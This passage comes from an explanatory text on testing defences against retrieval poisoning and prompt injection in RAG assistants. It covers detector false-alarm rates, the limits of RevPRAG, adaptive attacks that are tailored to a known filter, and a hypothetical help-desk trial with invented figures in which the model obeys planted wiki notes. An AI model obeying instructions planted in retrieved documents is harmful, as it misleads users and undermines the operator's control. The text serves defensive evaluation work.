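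When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one in 1,000 of the help desk's answers is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 answers, it would flag 98 poisoned ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

The experiment also used two unusually distinct classes: correct answers based on accurate texts, and the attacker's answers based on planted texts. A real assistant sometimes gives wrong answers without being attacked, and the experiment doesn't show how RevPRAG would label those.

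RevPRAG needs white-box access to the language model, so a company that rents its model through an API usually can't use it. The tests used small models that are now old, such as GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, and the planted texts contained falsehoods, not commands. Tan and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

In most of these trials, the researchers chose the planted texts without considering the defence, then switched the defence on. An attacker who learns about a defence can write a different text. If $S(x,d)$ is the success rate of text $x$ against defence $d$, and $x_0$ is a text written without regard to that defence, then

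$$\max_x S(x,d)\ \ge\ S(x_0,d)$$

The usual trial measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds against a defence, but the operator's risk from a capable attacker is closer to the success rate of attacks adapted to that defence. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.0, adapted attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones in most cases.

An adaptive test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the tester may not find the most effective attack text. Thornton's first attempt to adapt the attack to hybrid search failed in all 25 configurations. In the second, hybrid search retrieved both documents in all 25 trials, though on the smaller corpus. If Thornton had stopped after the first attempt, hybrid search would have looked like a much stronger defence than it was.

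A tester should report how much the attacker knew and how many drafts the attacker tried. The attacker should be able to see the filter's rules and its score for each draft, but not the questions for the final test. The operator should freeze the filter's settings before that test and keep the successful attack texts private.

### Reporting a trial at the help desk

Suppose the help desk wants to test a filter between its retriever and its model. The testers plant the paper-jam note in the wiki, as before, and ask 200 new questions about paper jams, first with the filter off and then with it on. They then repeat the test with a note written by a colleague who knows how the filter works.

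To measure the clean-query loss, they remove the note and ask 500 ordinary questions from the logs. For each question, staff have already identified a document with the right answer. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Filter off | Filter on, original note | Filter on, adapted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note reached the prompt | 164 of 200 (82%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
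| Model obeyed it | 108 of 200 (54%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Right document reached the prompt, nothing planted | 460 of 500 (92%) | 449 of 500 (89.8%) | Same as original note |

The filter seems to stop nearly nine in ten otherwise successful attacks that use the original note, but it stops fewer than half of those that use the adapted note. The operator should plan around the lower figure. In all three columns, the model obeyed about two-thirds of the notes it received, so the filter works by keeping notes out of the prompt and doesn't make the model more resistant.

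Even when nobody is attacking, the share of ordinary questions that retrieve the right document falls by 2.2 percentage points with the filter on. A help desk that answers 10,000 questions a month would retrieve the right document for about 220 fewer of them.

Because the testers asked the same questions with the filter on and off, they can report how individual results changed, as Dahal and Xiong recommend. If $P$ is the share of questions on which the filter prevented a success and $J$ is the share on which it introduced one, the net reduction is $P-J$. With the original note, the filter might have prevented 97 successes and introduced two, which would account for the fall from 108 to 13. On the ordinary questions, it might have removed the right document 14 times and made room for it three times.

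The testers can also rerun each successful attack with the planted note removed from the prompt. When Dahal and Xiong did this on Natural Questions with the larger attack, it eliminated 87 of the 90 false answers that had appeared only under attack. At the help desk, if the code still appeared without the note, the testers would suspect another copy or a saved memory.

None of this requires model weights, but the testers need to log the results before filtering, the filter's score and decision for each result, and the final prompt. They should also break down the wrongly removed documents by ingestion path. Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average can hide repeated removals of one publisher's pages. If 12 of the 14 wrongly removed documents were customers' tickets, the filter would mainly be blocking the information the company set up the ticket form to collect.
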